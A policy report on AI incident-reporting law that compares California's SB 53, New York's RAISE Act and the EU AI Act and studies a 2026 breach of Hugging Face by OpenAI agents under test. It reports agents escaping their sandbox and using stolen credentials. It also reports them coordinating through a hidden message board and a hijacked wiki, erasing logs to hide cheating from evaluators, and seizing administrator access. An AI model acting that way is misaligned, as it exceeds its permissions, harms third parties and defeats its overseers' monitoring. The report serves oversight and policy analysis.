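Frontier AI developers have few incident-reporting duties. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the largest models to report incidents. The EU AI Act places a similar duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a voluntary code of practice sets out how signatories will comply. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

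| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office | European AI Office |
| Trigger | Death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model, or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; dangerous deception of the developer | Same definition as California | Serious harm to health, critical infrastructure, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
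| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Near misses | Only dangerous deception | Only dangerous deception | Not covered | Covered if the developer judges them important enough |
| Testing inside the company | Covered, except for deception in a test designed to provoke it | Same as California | Act excludes research and testing before release | Risk assessment starts before release, but the reporting duty rests on the Act |
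| Power to investigate | The office reviews reports, and the attorney general can sue | The attorney general can sue | The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and require changes | As under the Act |
| In effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Published July 2025 |

California's 24-hour deadline applies only to an event that already meets the state's definition of a critical safety incident, so it is less demanding than it looks. If a model escaped its developer's control and put hospital patients in danger, the developer would not have to report it until someone died or was injured, unless the model had also deceived the developer in the way the law describes.

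According to Sidhu and colleagues, New York's legislators had tied reporting to far larger disasters, with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, before they adopted California's definition. The shared definition spares developers from applying two tests to one event, but an event outside it will go unreported in both states, so the second duty adds little chance of catching what the first misses.

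The EU's AI Act has a separate schedule for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring. Their providers have two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. The reporting duty for general-purpose models doesn't specify a number of days, so it is hard to prove that a report was late. The code of practice sets deadlines, but only for companies that sign it.

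The code also defines near misses but usually doesn't require them in incident reports. The AI Office learns of a near miss fastest if the developer decides that it seriously undermines the case for the model's safety and updates its safety documents. The developer therefore decides whether to disclose the near miss, even though it would suffer from the disclosure.

### Twenty other jurisdictions

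Most governments have less than this. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. The sample counts the EU as one of the twenty and excludes the United States and China.

Eight of the twenty had no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI: Canada, Chile, Nigeria, Peru, South Africa, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates. France and Germany had none of their own but are bound by EU law. Companies in the eight may still have to report some AI incidents under other laws. Schwab and colleagues looked only for rules aimed at general-purpose AI, so they would not count an ordinary data-breach law even if it applied to the same event.

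For each duty in the remaining jurisdictions, they asked who receives the report, what triggers it, how soon it is due, and what happens if a company fails to send it. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend a report. Nineteen of these specify no consequence for failing to report, and only three specify both a deadline and a consequence. Two of the three are EU rules, and the third covers the use of generative AI in Brazil's courts.

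Many of the 27 also fall on someone other than the company that built the model. Korea's financial regulators, for example, ask financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident could threaten the wider financial system, even before it happens. This request covers near misses better than the EU's code does, but it is voluntary and applies to one industry. Among the twenty, only EU law puts a binding duty on model providers.

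Some governments add AI to a reporting system they already run. This is quick and uses officials who know the companies, but the system still requires reports only for the kinds of events it was designed to cover. Schwab and colleagues point out that even a serious AI incident may require no report if it exposes no personal data, interrupts no service and involves no suspicious payment.

No provision in the sample requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. If similar agents from three developers escaped their test environments in the same way, each developer might report one odd event, or none, and no authority would be responsible for noticing the pattern.

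The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports a similarly low figure, with fewer than 30% of 24 countries having reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Its tests are stricter, though, because they cover conduct as well as rules.

### An agent enters a hospital supplier's network

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic each published accounts of AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems or people during evaluations. Schwab and colleagues note that the institute recorded 19 such events in ten evaluation runs.

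In a hypothetical incident, a Californian developer is testing an unreleased model on programming tasks. The model finds a way onto the internet and breaks into the systems of a company that stores appointment records for hospitals in the United States and Germany. It opens the records of several thousand patients in each country. Nobody is hurt, and the hospitals keep running. The developer notices the next day and stops the test.

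| Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Only if the agent deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk |
| Developer | New York's new office | 72 hours | Not before January 2027, and then only on the same condition |
| Developer | European AI Office | Without undue delay, or within days under the code | Doubtful, because the model is unreleased |
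| Supplier | American hospitals | 60 days at most | Yes, once the supplier knows |
| American hospitals | US health department and patients | 60 days at most | Yes, once the hospitals know |
| Supplier | CISA | 72 hours | Not until the CIRCIA rule takes effect, and only if the rule covers the supplier |
| Supplier | German hospitals | Without undue delay | Yes, once the supplier knows |
| German hospitals | Data-protection authority | 72 hours | Yes, unless the breach is unlikely to put patients at risk |
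| Supplier | Germany's cybersecurity authority | 24 hours for a first warning, 72 for a fuller report | If the law covers the supplier and the break-in was serious enough |

The AI Office row is the hardest to settle. Opening patient records may breach data-protection law, which protects a fundamental right, so the event could count as a serious incident even though nobody was hurt. But the AI Act generally excludes testing before a model goes on the market, except for "testing in real world conditions". That means a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental break-in doesn't fit that description well. A developer that had signed the code might still report within five days, because the code covers serious cybersecurity breaches.

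Only the supplier and the hospitals have clear duties in the table, and their deadlines start only when they learn of the break-in. The developer learns of it first, but none of the frontier AI laws in the earlier table requires the developer to tell the supplier. It might still do so for fear of lawsuits or a criminal investigation.

Suppose the developer says nothing and the supplier discovers the break-in after 14 days, the median Mandiant found for intrusions in 2025. If the supplier is covered, Germany's cybersecurity authority should hear by day 15. In the United States, the supplier has up to 60 days to tell the hospitals, and the hospitals then have up to 60 more to tell the health department, so the department might not hear until day 134. Because the developer noticed on day 1, the reporting delay for the event as a whole is two weeks, but the delay for the American health department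 could be more than four months.

Those reports might not mention AI. The supplier would see an unknown intruder using stolen passwords, and German officials would receive a report of what looked like an ordinary hospital data breach. The German officials would have no duty to tell the AI Office, and American officials would have no duty to tell the Germans. Only the developer would have the information that connects the two breaches to one model.

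Small changes to the facts would change which reporting duties apply. If the agent had mapped the network and left without opening any patient records, the duties to report a breach of patient data would not apply, even though the developer would have learned just as much about what its model could do. If a patient had died because the break-in disabled a hospital system, California's definition would probably apply and the EU's would be much more likely to, but the report would come too late to prevent the death.

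### How many duties leave large gaps

This example involves many duties because lawmakers wrote them to protect different things, such as patients' privacy, investors and essential services. The duties overlap because a successful attack often harms several of these at once. They leave gaps because nearly all of them apply only when one of those things has been harmed or clearly threatened, and most apply to the victim.

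A little set notation shows why a count of duties says nothing about the size of the gap. Let T₁ be the set of events that the first duty covers, T₂ the set for the second, and so on up to Tₙ. Then:

events that nobody must report = all events outside T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ

A new duty that covers only events that existing duties already cover adds one to the count but doesn't narrow the gap. Suppose ten agencies each require a report when someone steals customer records. A company that loses those records must file ten reports, but a developer whose AI agent enters a stranger's network and takes nothing may not have to file any. Aligning the ten definitions and deadlines would save the company a lot of work but wouldn't change what the developer has to report.

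Who must report matters as much as what triggers the report. A reporting duty is of little use if the victim or developer it falls on hasn't detected the attack. Requiring both to report gives authorities two separate sources of information, which theory suggests is worth more than sending one company's report to another agency.

Requiring a report of everything an agent does wrong in a test would probably burden companies and officials with many reports of minor misbehaviour, since ten evaluation runs produced nineteen events. A narrower duty could apply whenever an agent under test enters a system that belongs to someone else, whether or not it does any damage. Developers could follow this rule without first estimating catastrophic risk. The supplier in the example would be much more likely to hear about the break-in if the developer had to tell it too.

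## The 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as a live test

The imagined break-in at the hospital supplier closely resembles a real one. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No one suffered physical harm, but authorities in the United States and Europe had to work out which of their laws, if any, applied.

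OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack computer systems, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to get an accurate result. The agents went to Hugging Face looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never intended to release, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Sol came out the same month.

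### What each company knew

OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) supply most of the dates that matter for oversight.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices agents reaching the internet without permission |
| June 27 | A security tool flags suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents cause an outage |
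| July 7 | The tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the breach and says it has told law enforcement |
| July 19 | A new alert prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20 | OpenAI recognises its own agents as the likely cause and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

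Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16, that it had detected the breach "earlier this week". It probably did so on or about July 13, because the attack ended that day and Hugging Face was the one that stopped it.

OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem nearly eight weeks before the company understood it. The team that noticed the unauthorised internet access in late May also saw an agent using an improvised message board to exchange information with other agents. The people who led the response to the outage that began on July 4 did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered. They fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests restarted. California's vehicle regulator did not learn of the dragging for a similar reason, because information did not reach the people who needed it, but at OpenAI this happened within a single company.

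The June 27 alert reached the right people, so this was a different kind of failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that responders traced the activity to agents using the message board to move through the network, but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded sooner to some early signals.

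OpenAI already had software that reads models' written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably too favorable, since OpenAI made it after studying the attack. Under a new OpenAI rule, responders to the most severe alerts should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like the automatic trading halts, this rule makes stopping the default.

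The two companies found the cause by comparing evidence. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact a day earlier, based on a conference talk by OpenAI. On July 20 OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials that OpenAI had found in its investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because the intruder had used them, and the name of an OpenAI server also appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.

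Neither company could identify the cause alone, which supports the prediction that separate sources of information matter more than extra readers of one source. If the companies had compared their information earlier, they might also have prevented further damage. OpenAI reports that between July 13 and July 19, after Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its systems, the agents turned back to OpenAI's internal network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

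Hugging Face met an obstacle unrelated to regulators when it tried to use AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. The commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini identifies these models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face finished the analysis with a Chinese open-weight model on its own computers, and says this took hours instead of the usual days.

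### How authorities found out

Hugging Face did not say which law enforcement agencies it had told or when, and the exact date is still unclear. Fifteen state attorneys general later wrote that the company had gone to the FBI, but the FBI declined to comment to Forlini. On July 16 Hugging Face did not know which model had attacked it, so law enforcement received a report of an unknown intruder, much as the FBI had from Equifax in 2017. An agency looking for a criminal is not in a position to supervise an AI developer's tests.

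OpenAI has said less about its own contacts with government. In the week OpenAI disclosed its role, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI's (2026) public statement that week did not mention these contacts.

California's frontier AI law did not require a report of the breach. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that it "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and a break-in at another company is not enough by itself.

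The event probably came closest to qualifying under the law's provision on models that dangerously deceive their developers. OpenAI's technical report, published 16 days after the hearing, describes attempts by the models to erase or alter logs so that evaluators would not notice them cheating. KQED says the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only deception in a test designed to provoke it, and OpenAI was testing hacking. The deception would still have had to materially increase the risk of catastrophe, so the office might well have reached the same answer even with better evidence. The office has not changed its position, and a spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

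Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains that developers must also send the office periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. Such a summary could warn officials that a company's test environments are weak, but only if the company has noticed the weakness, and only when the next summary is due. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

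Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the present law, believes his earlier bill would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, and its replacement left out mandatory outside audits. Those audits might have helped more than a wider reporting duty, because OpenAI's leaders could not report what their staff had not told them. An auditor could have asked in June why agents were reaching the internet. Newsom's office responds that the present law was designed to be updated as threats change. OpenAI, which opposed the vetoed bill, now wants the present law strengthened.

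OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about a different episode, in which agents took over a German wiki. There is no public confirmation that it filed one about the Hugging Face breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that the AI Act's reporting duty applies once a model is on the market, and that the model mainly responsible for the breach was not on the market.

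That argument may not cover Sol. Agents running on it reproduced one of the exploits against Hugging Face and copied some private evaluation data to a public page. If Sol was already on sale in the EU by then, its part in the breach might have been reportable even though the research model's was not. OpenAI has also signed the EU code of practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Newsquawk's *European Commission says it is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI* shows that the Commission was discussing the hacking incidents with both companies, but the Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August.

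### From a letter to subpoenas

State attorneys general moved first in public, using laws that protect consumers.

| Authority | Date in 2026 | Power cited or used | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's | August 3 | Consumer-protection and data-privacy laws | Letter asking OpenAI to preserve records and stop similar tests |
| Alabama's attorney general | August 20 | Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Subpoena with 16 requests, due September 14 |
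| California's attorney general | Early September | State law | Investigation, then a subpoena on September 30 |
| Members of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee | By mid-September | Congressional oversight | Letters to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| FTC | Confirmed September 30 | Civil investigative demands, in preparation | Investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies |
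| Delaware's Department of Justice | Reported November 2 | Investigative subpoena | Investigation of OpenAI |

The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) published, listed 11 categories of records. In it, the attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop evaluations that prompt models to carry out complex attacks until it could show it could run them safely. They could not enforce that request without going to court. They had also written the letter from press reports and the two companies' statements, so 15 offices had no more information than one would have had.

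Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, had signed that letter, and seventeen days later his office subpoenaed OpenAI. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) demands all documents about the breach, the safety measures for the tests and any similar incidents. The office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the investigation as a test of whether OpenAI's failure to keep its products safe broke consumer law. It is uncertain whether that law applies, because deceptive-practices cases usually depend on what a company told its customers, and the direct victim here was another business.

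One request is also in tension with the August letter, in which the 15 states demanded that no OpenAI employee suffer for protected whistleblowing. Alabama then told the company to identify everyone who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing. The answers could lead investigators to witnesses whom OpenAI would not volunteer, but requiring the company to compile a list of its internal critics might discourage other employees from raising concerns.

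California's inquiry is broader. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the September 30 subpoena as part of an investigation of "incidents", a plural that *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (Dempsey) highlights. Bonta also said he was monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. The FTC's inquiry covers several companies too. *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) reports that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in July, so the disclosure cannot have prompted it.

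Florida, another of the 15 states, has tried to restrict OpenAI directly. On September 28 its attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction, alleging inadequate safety measures. The next day, a public interest law group sued the company over the breach.

Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* describes congressional letters seeking answers from Altman. Mission Local reports that members of Congress have demanded key records "to little avail". Unlike a subpoena, a letter from an individual member does not compel a company to answer.

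Other governments' responses are harder to trace. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says it is working with dozens of regulatory agencies around the world on unintended behaviour by its agents. That figure does not show how many of the agencies could compel OpenAI to answer. The official inquiries were still open in early December.

The order in which the states acted fits the worry, raised by the bank studies, that the authority closest to a company may be the slowest to act. Alabama issued its subpoena 30 days after OpenAI's disclosure. California, where OpenAI is based, took 71 days to issue one, and Delaware's became public after 104. *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) notes that Delaware had approved OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit structure a year earlier, and that California's attorney general had reached an agreement with the company over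 that change. But both offices may have been getting answers informally in the meantime. California also acted early against xAI, so the pattern across cases is weak.

### Which kinds of failure occurred

The clearest failure was a jurisdictional gap. California's law did not require OpenAI to report an intrusion that injured nobody, and the EU's probably did not cover the unreleased model behind most of the intrusion. The gap also applied to an obvious near miss inside OpenAI. On July 5, the company found that its agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service. It told the software's supplier about the flaw the next day, but neither state nor EU law clearly required it to tell an authority.

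There is little evidence that the authorities were inattentive, because none is known to have had a warning before mid-July. The states wrote to OpenAI 13 days after the breach became public. The FTC's case is less certain, because it was already looking at AI companies' safety but was still preparing its formal demands 71 days after OpenAI's disclosure. It may just have been slow, since nothing suggests it was waiting for the states.

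Earlier oversight did not help with detection. By June 13, a coalition of 42 state attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI over user safety, data practices and child protection (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). Agents had been reaching the internet without permission since May, but to learn this the attorneys general would have had to ask about internal testing, and the company's leaders would have had to know the answer. The FTC was in much the same position when Uber hid its second breach, although Uber's security chief concealed what he knew, while OpenAI's staff had failed to understand what their agents were doing.

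There has been less duplicated inquiry than there may appear to be. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* finds that six of Alabama's 16 requests copy the August letter almost word for word. But the letter asked OpenAI to keep the records, and the subpoena ordered it to hand them over, so Alabama was following up the states' joint demand. California and Delaware, which did not sign the letter, have since issued their own subpoenas. If their wording is close to Alabama's, OpenAI can reuse most of its answers, though small differences between requests would create more work than exact copies.

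The inquiries could not have delayed containment, because OpenAI stopped the tests on July 20 and halted all work on the research model by July 25, nine days before the first letter. They could still take time from the people repairing the company's systems, but there is no record of how much they have taken.

Some of the overlap is useful redundancy. The best independent account so far comes from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups that OpenAI invited in. They found that about 1,200 agents discovered the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. But Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited their work to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. The groups also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had investigated and repaired the damage. The review therefore didn't cover what OpenAI's staff knew in May or what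 they did about it.

Alabama's subpoena covers that, including everything about when and how OpenAI became aware of the breach. A compulsory demand does not require the company's consent to each topic, so it can obtain information that a voluntary review leaves out. Ashley Taylor, a lawyer quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke's *OpenAI Subpoenaed Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026), expects Alabama to share what it receives with the other states, which would give them evidence beyond OpenAI's public account.

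### Fast detection, late understanding

The delays depend heavily on which date is used as the start of the event. The table shows them measured from July 8, when the agents got back onto the internet and went on to attack Hugging Face, and from May 26, the date of the first unintended internet access recorded in OpenAI's timeline.

| | Counted from July 8 | Counted from May 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | About 5 days | Days at most |
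| Reporting delay | About 3 days at most | Up to 71 days |
| Action delay | About 38 days, until Alabama's subpoena | About 86 days |
| Explanation delay | 49 days, until OpenAI's technical report | 92 days |

Measured from July 8, detection was much faster than in any of the three data breaches examined earlier. Hugging Face deserves the credit for that and for reporting the breach quickly, but it could not identify OpenAI in its report. Measured from May, detection was almost immediate but did no good. The 71-day count ends on August 5, when OpenAI described the May events at a security conference, though it may have told some authority privately before then.

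The action delay also makes the authorities' response look better than it was, because it counts a subpoena, which is binding but only demands evidence. As in the Citigroup case, an emergency order would have come after the company had stopped the activity, so the slow official response did no visible harm.

The explanation of the Hugging Face breach came faster than in the earlier cases, mainly because the companies wrote it themselves. For the flash crash and the Treasury market, the delay ended only when government agencies published their findings. By that stricter standard, the delay for the Hugging Face breach had reached 150 days on December 5 and had not ended.

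This breach was easier to handle than the next one may be, partly because the damage was limited. The agents took four private code repositories and some internal data, but Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets that other companies rely on, and OpenAI says its own customers lost nothing. As an AI company, Hugging Face also had software that caught the intrusion and the computing power to analyse it. Many hospitals and small suppliers have neither. For them, a more realistic guide is Mandiant's median of 14 days to discover an intrusion, which is more than four times as long as the attack on Hugging Face took.

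### What surfaced afterwards

The breach prompted OpenAI to review its records and others to examine the company. Some of what they found predated the breach.

| Event | When it happened | Who found it | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents used four accounts on four other services during the attack | July | OpenAI, in its review | July 28 |
| Agents in training used other people's exposed accounts at Hugging Face | May 13 and 26 | OpenAI, in its review | August 26 |
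| Agents took over a dormant German wiki | Spring | Outside researchers | Early September |

The May activity at Hugging Face is the most informative for a regulator. About six weeks before the breach, agents used strangers' login credentials there and once created a repository and a small application. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this to the July breach. Still, a rule requiring a report whenever an agent under test enters someone else's system would have led to a report on May 13 if OpenAI had been looking for such activity.

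According to The Next Web, OpenAI's agents occupied the wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts, using it to pass messages to each other. No official or internal monitor caught this, including OpenAI's own monitoring and the EU's AI Office. OpenAI confirmed the activity on September 5, after Reuters had reported that the company's leaders knew weeks earlier.

The Commission later confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about the wiki, but would not say when. Without that date, outsiders cannot judge whether the company met the AI Act's standard of reporting "without undue delay". The filing shows that a developer will sometimes report an event with no measurable harm. It is less clear whether OpenAI would have filed it if the researchers had not found the wiki.

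Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their AI systems gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, according to Mission Local. On July 20, the day before it admitted its role in the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI announced that it had paused another unreleased model after the model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub.

The total number is uncertain. Walker reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents in late September, some of them previously undisclosed. A search for every suspicious action will turn up many trivial ones. But if even one in a thousand resembled the wiki takeover, there would be dozens more, and a regulator that relied on reports of death or injury would hear about none of them.

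OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, and has promised its own framework. For now, each developer decides what to publish. Counting disclosures is a poor way to compare developers, because a company that searches its records thoroughly and publishes the results will look less safe than one that never searched.

### Who heard about Mythos

Three months before the breach, Anthropic had faced the opposite situation, a danger it knew about before anything had gone wrong. In April 2026 it held back general release of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in its hacking ability, and instead gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to KQED, a researcher had already challenged an early version to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did so, then went further and got onto the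 wider internet.

A developer that recognises a danger before release faces no detection delay. It can brief every relevant authority in advance, but it chooses which ones to tell.

Some authorities heard earlier and learned more than others. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, was testing Mythos Preview on its simulated networks in April. On May 11, the European Commission said it had met with Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access to the company's models, Reuters reported. By then, OpenAI had offered the Commission access to its cybersecurity features.

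Anthropic turned down a meeting about the risks from Mythos with members of the European Parliament and representatives of ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Declining one meeting is not a refusal to talk, and a company has a good reason to limit access to a model that can break into computers. But such a model can find flaws in software that hospitals and power companies use across Europe, and ENISA, which helps protect them, was relying on a private company to make time for a meeting.

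OpenAI lost that choice in July because Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the breach before OpenAI knew it had anything to disclose. The Mythos case had no victim, so an authority without a legal right to information had to wait to be offered it. The Commission said it would make sure it received access, if needed, once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on June 9, almost two months before those powers began.

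## How well councils, lead agencies and shared reporting have worked

Anthropic could choose which authorities to brief about Mythos because no government had settled beforehand who needed to know. Legislators who want to settle such questions without merging agencies usually create a council where the agencies meet, put one agency in charge, or set up a shared channel for reports. Regulators of finance, personal data and computer security have used these remedies long enough to judge the results.

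### The Financial Stability Oversight Council

Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council in 2010, partly because some of the companies at the centre of the 2008 crisis had escaped close supervision. The Treasury Secretary chairs it. The other nine voting members are an independent insurance expert and the heads of eight agencies, including the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC.

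The Council's main power is to close jurisdictional gaps one company at a time. If two-thirds of the voting members agree, including the Treasury Secretary, it can put a large nonbank financial company under the Federal Reserve's supervision. By the end of 2025 it had done this four times, and all four designations had ended.

| Company | Start | End | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 | Council vote |
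| GE Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 | Council vote, after the company had sold much of its business |
| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 | Council vote |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | Court ruling |

The first designations came three years after the law passed. MetLife was designated 17 months after learning it had reached the final stage of review, and a judge struck down the designation 15 months later. The judge found that the Council had ignored the cost to MetLife and departed from its own guidance without explanation.

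The Council's four designations may understate its influence. GE Capital became smaller and safer partly to escape its designation. Other companies may have avoided risks to keep from being designated, although nobody can count those companies.

When a danger comes from a common practice instead of one company, the Council can only make recommendations. In August 2012 the SEC's chair dropped a plan to make money market funds safer because three of the five commissioners opposed it. In November the Council published a draft recommendation. If the Council had finalized it, the SEC would have had 90 days to adopt it or explain in writing why not. The Council never finalized it, but the SEC adopted its own reforms 20 months after the draft, in July 2014. Pressure from the other regulators probably helped, though investors still rushed out of some of these funds in March 2020.

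The Council has also changed how readily it will use its main power, designation. In 2019 it adopted guidance that favoured working through existing regulators and required a cost-benefit analysis before any designation. It dropped both provisions in 2023. In December 2025 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Council would give more weight to economic growth, and announced a working group on AI.

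None of these powers suits an emergency. Even with the Council in place, regulators did not quickly explain the 2014 swing in the Treasury market, and when Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Council's individual members held the decisive legal powers. An AI council with similar powers could help most by deciding, well before an incident, which agency will supervise a developer that has no supervisor.

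### The UK's voluntary forum

Britain's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum has even less formal power. The Competition and Markets Authority, the ICO and Ofcom set it up in July 2020, and the FCA joined as a full member in April 2021. It has a small staff and publishes a yearly work plan, but it cannot tell its four members what to do.

The members of the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum have regularly published joint research on algorithms and joint statements on how competition, privacy and online safety law fit together. In April 2024 they began a one-year pilot called the AI and Digital Hub, which gave companies a single informal answer to questions that involved more than one regulator. This addresses the inconsistent demands that Kalmenovitz and colleagues found costly for American companies, before a company has built anything.

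The forum's 2025–26 work plan also covered AI agents. In autumn 2025 it asked companies where its members' rules were unclear or got in the way of agents that act on a customer's behalf. The answers could reveal gaps early, because an agent that shops, moves money and handles personal data could concern all four regulators at once. But this kind of consultation covers products that companies want to sell, not an agent that escapes from a test, and neither the AI Security Institute nor the National Cyber Security Centre, which helps victims of cyberattacks, is a member of the forum.

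In December 2021 a House of Lords committee recommended a legal duty for regulators to consult each other and a stronger body that could resolve conflicts by directing its members. The government kept the forum voluntary.

In the Grok case, the ICO's inquiry covered part of what Ofcom could not investigate. It is unclear how much the forum contributed to this, since regulators can also contact each other without it. The forum could not extend Ofcom's powers, because only Parliament can do that.

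### Europe's lead authority for personal data

The GDPR goes further and puts one authority in charge. Under its "one-stop-shop", the data-protection authority in the country where a company has its main European office leads any case that crosses borders. Many large technology companies chose Ireland, so the Irish Data Protection Commission leads many of the biggest cases. The procedure has four steps:

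1. The lead authority investigates and drafts a decision.
2. Other authorities with an interest have four weeks to object.
3. If the lead authority rejects an objection, the European Data Protection Board, on which all the national authorities sit, settles the dispute. It normally has one month, or two for a complex case.
4. The lead authority issues a final decision that follows the Board's ruling.

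In four disputed Irish cases, the other authorities secured much larger fines than the lead authority had proposed.

| Case | Irish proposal | Final fine | Total time | Time after the draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, for reporting a breach late | €135,000–€275,000 | €450,000 | 23 months | 7 months |
| WhatsApp, for telling users too little | €30–€50 million | €225 million | 33 months | 8 months |
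| Facebook, for its legal basis for advertising | €28–€36 million | €210 million | 55 months | 15 months |
| Meta, for sending data to the United States | No fine | €1.2 billion | 33 months | 10 months |

The Irish authority was working on its own for nearly three-quarters of the time these cases took, so disagreement between authorities does not explain most of the delay. The cases took 144 months in total, and only 40 of those came after it had circulated a draft. Disputes probably take up an even smaller share of the time in ordinary cases, because these are some of the largest and most contested.

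The Twitter case is the closest to incident reporting. The company told the Irish authority about a breach a few days late, and the authorities took almost two years to fine it for the delay.

A new EU regulation sets the missing deadline. From April 2027, a lead authority will have 15 months to circulate a draft decision, or up to 27 months in the most complex cases. Cases under a simpler procedure will have a 12-month limit. The Facebook draft took about 40 months, so the new rule could have shortened it by at least 13 months. It would have made little difference to the Twitter draft, which took 16 months.

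Deadlines in months are too slow for fast-moving harms, so the GDPR also lets any authority impose urgent measures in its own country for up to three months without waiting for the lead authority. Norway's authority used this power on July 14, 2023, to ban Meta from using personal data for certain advertising. To extend the ban across Europe, it needed a decision from the Board, which ruled in its favour 105 days later.

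Regulators can act faster where no lead authority exists. Italy's data-protection authority blocked ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, ten days after a fault had exposed some users' data. OpenAI had no European office at the time, so the one-stop-shop did not apply and Italy could act alone. The service returned 29 days later with changes to its privacy notices and controls.

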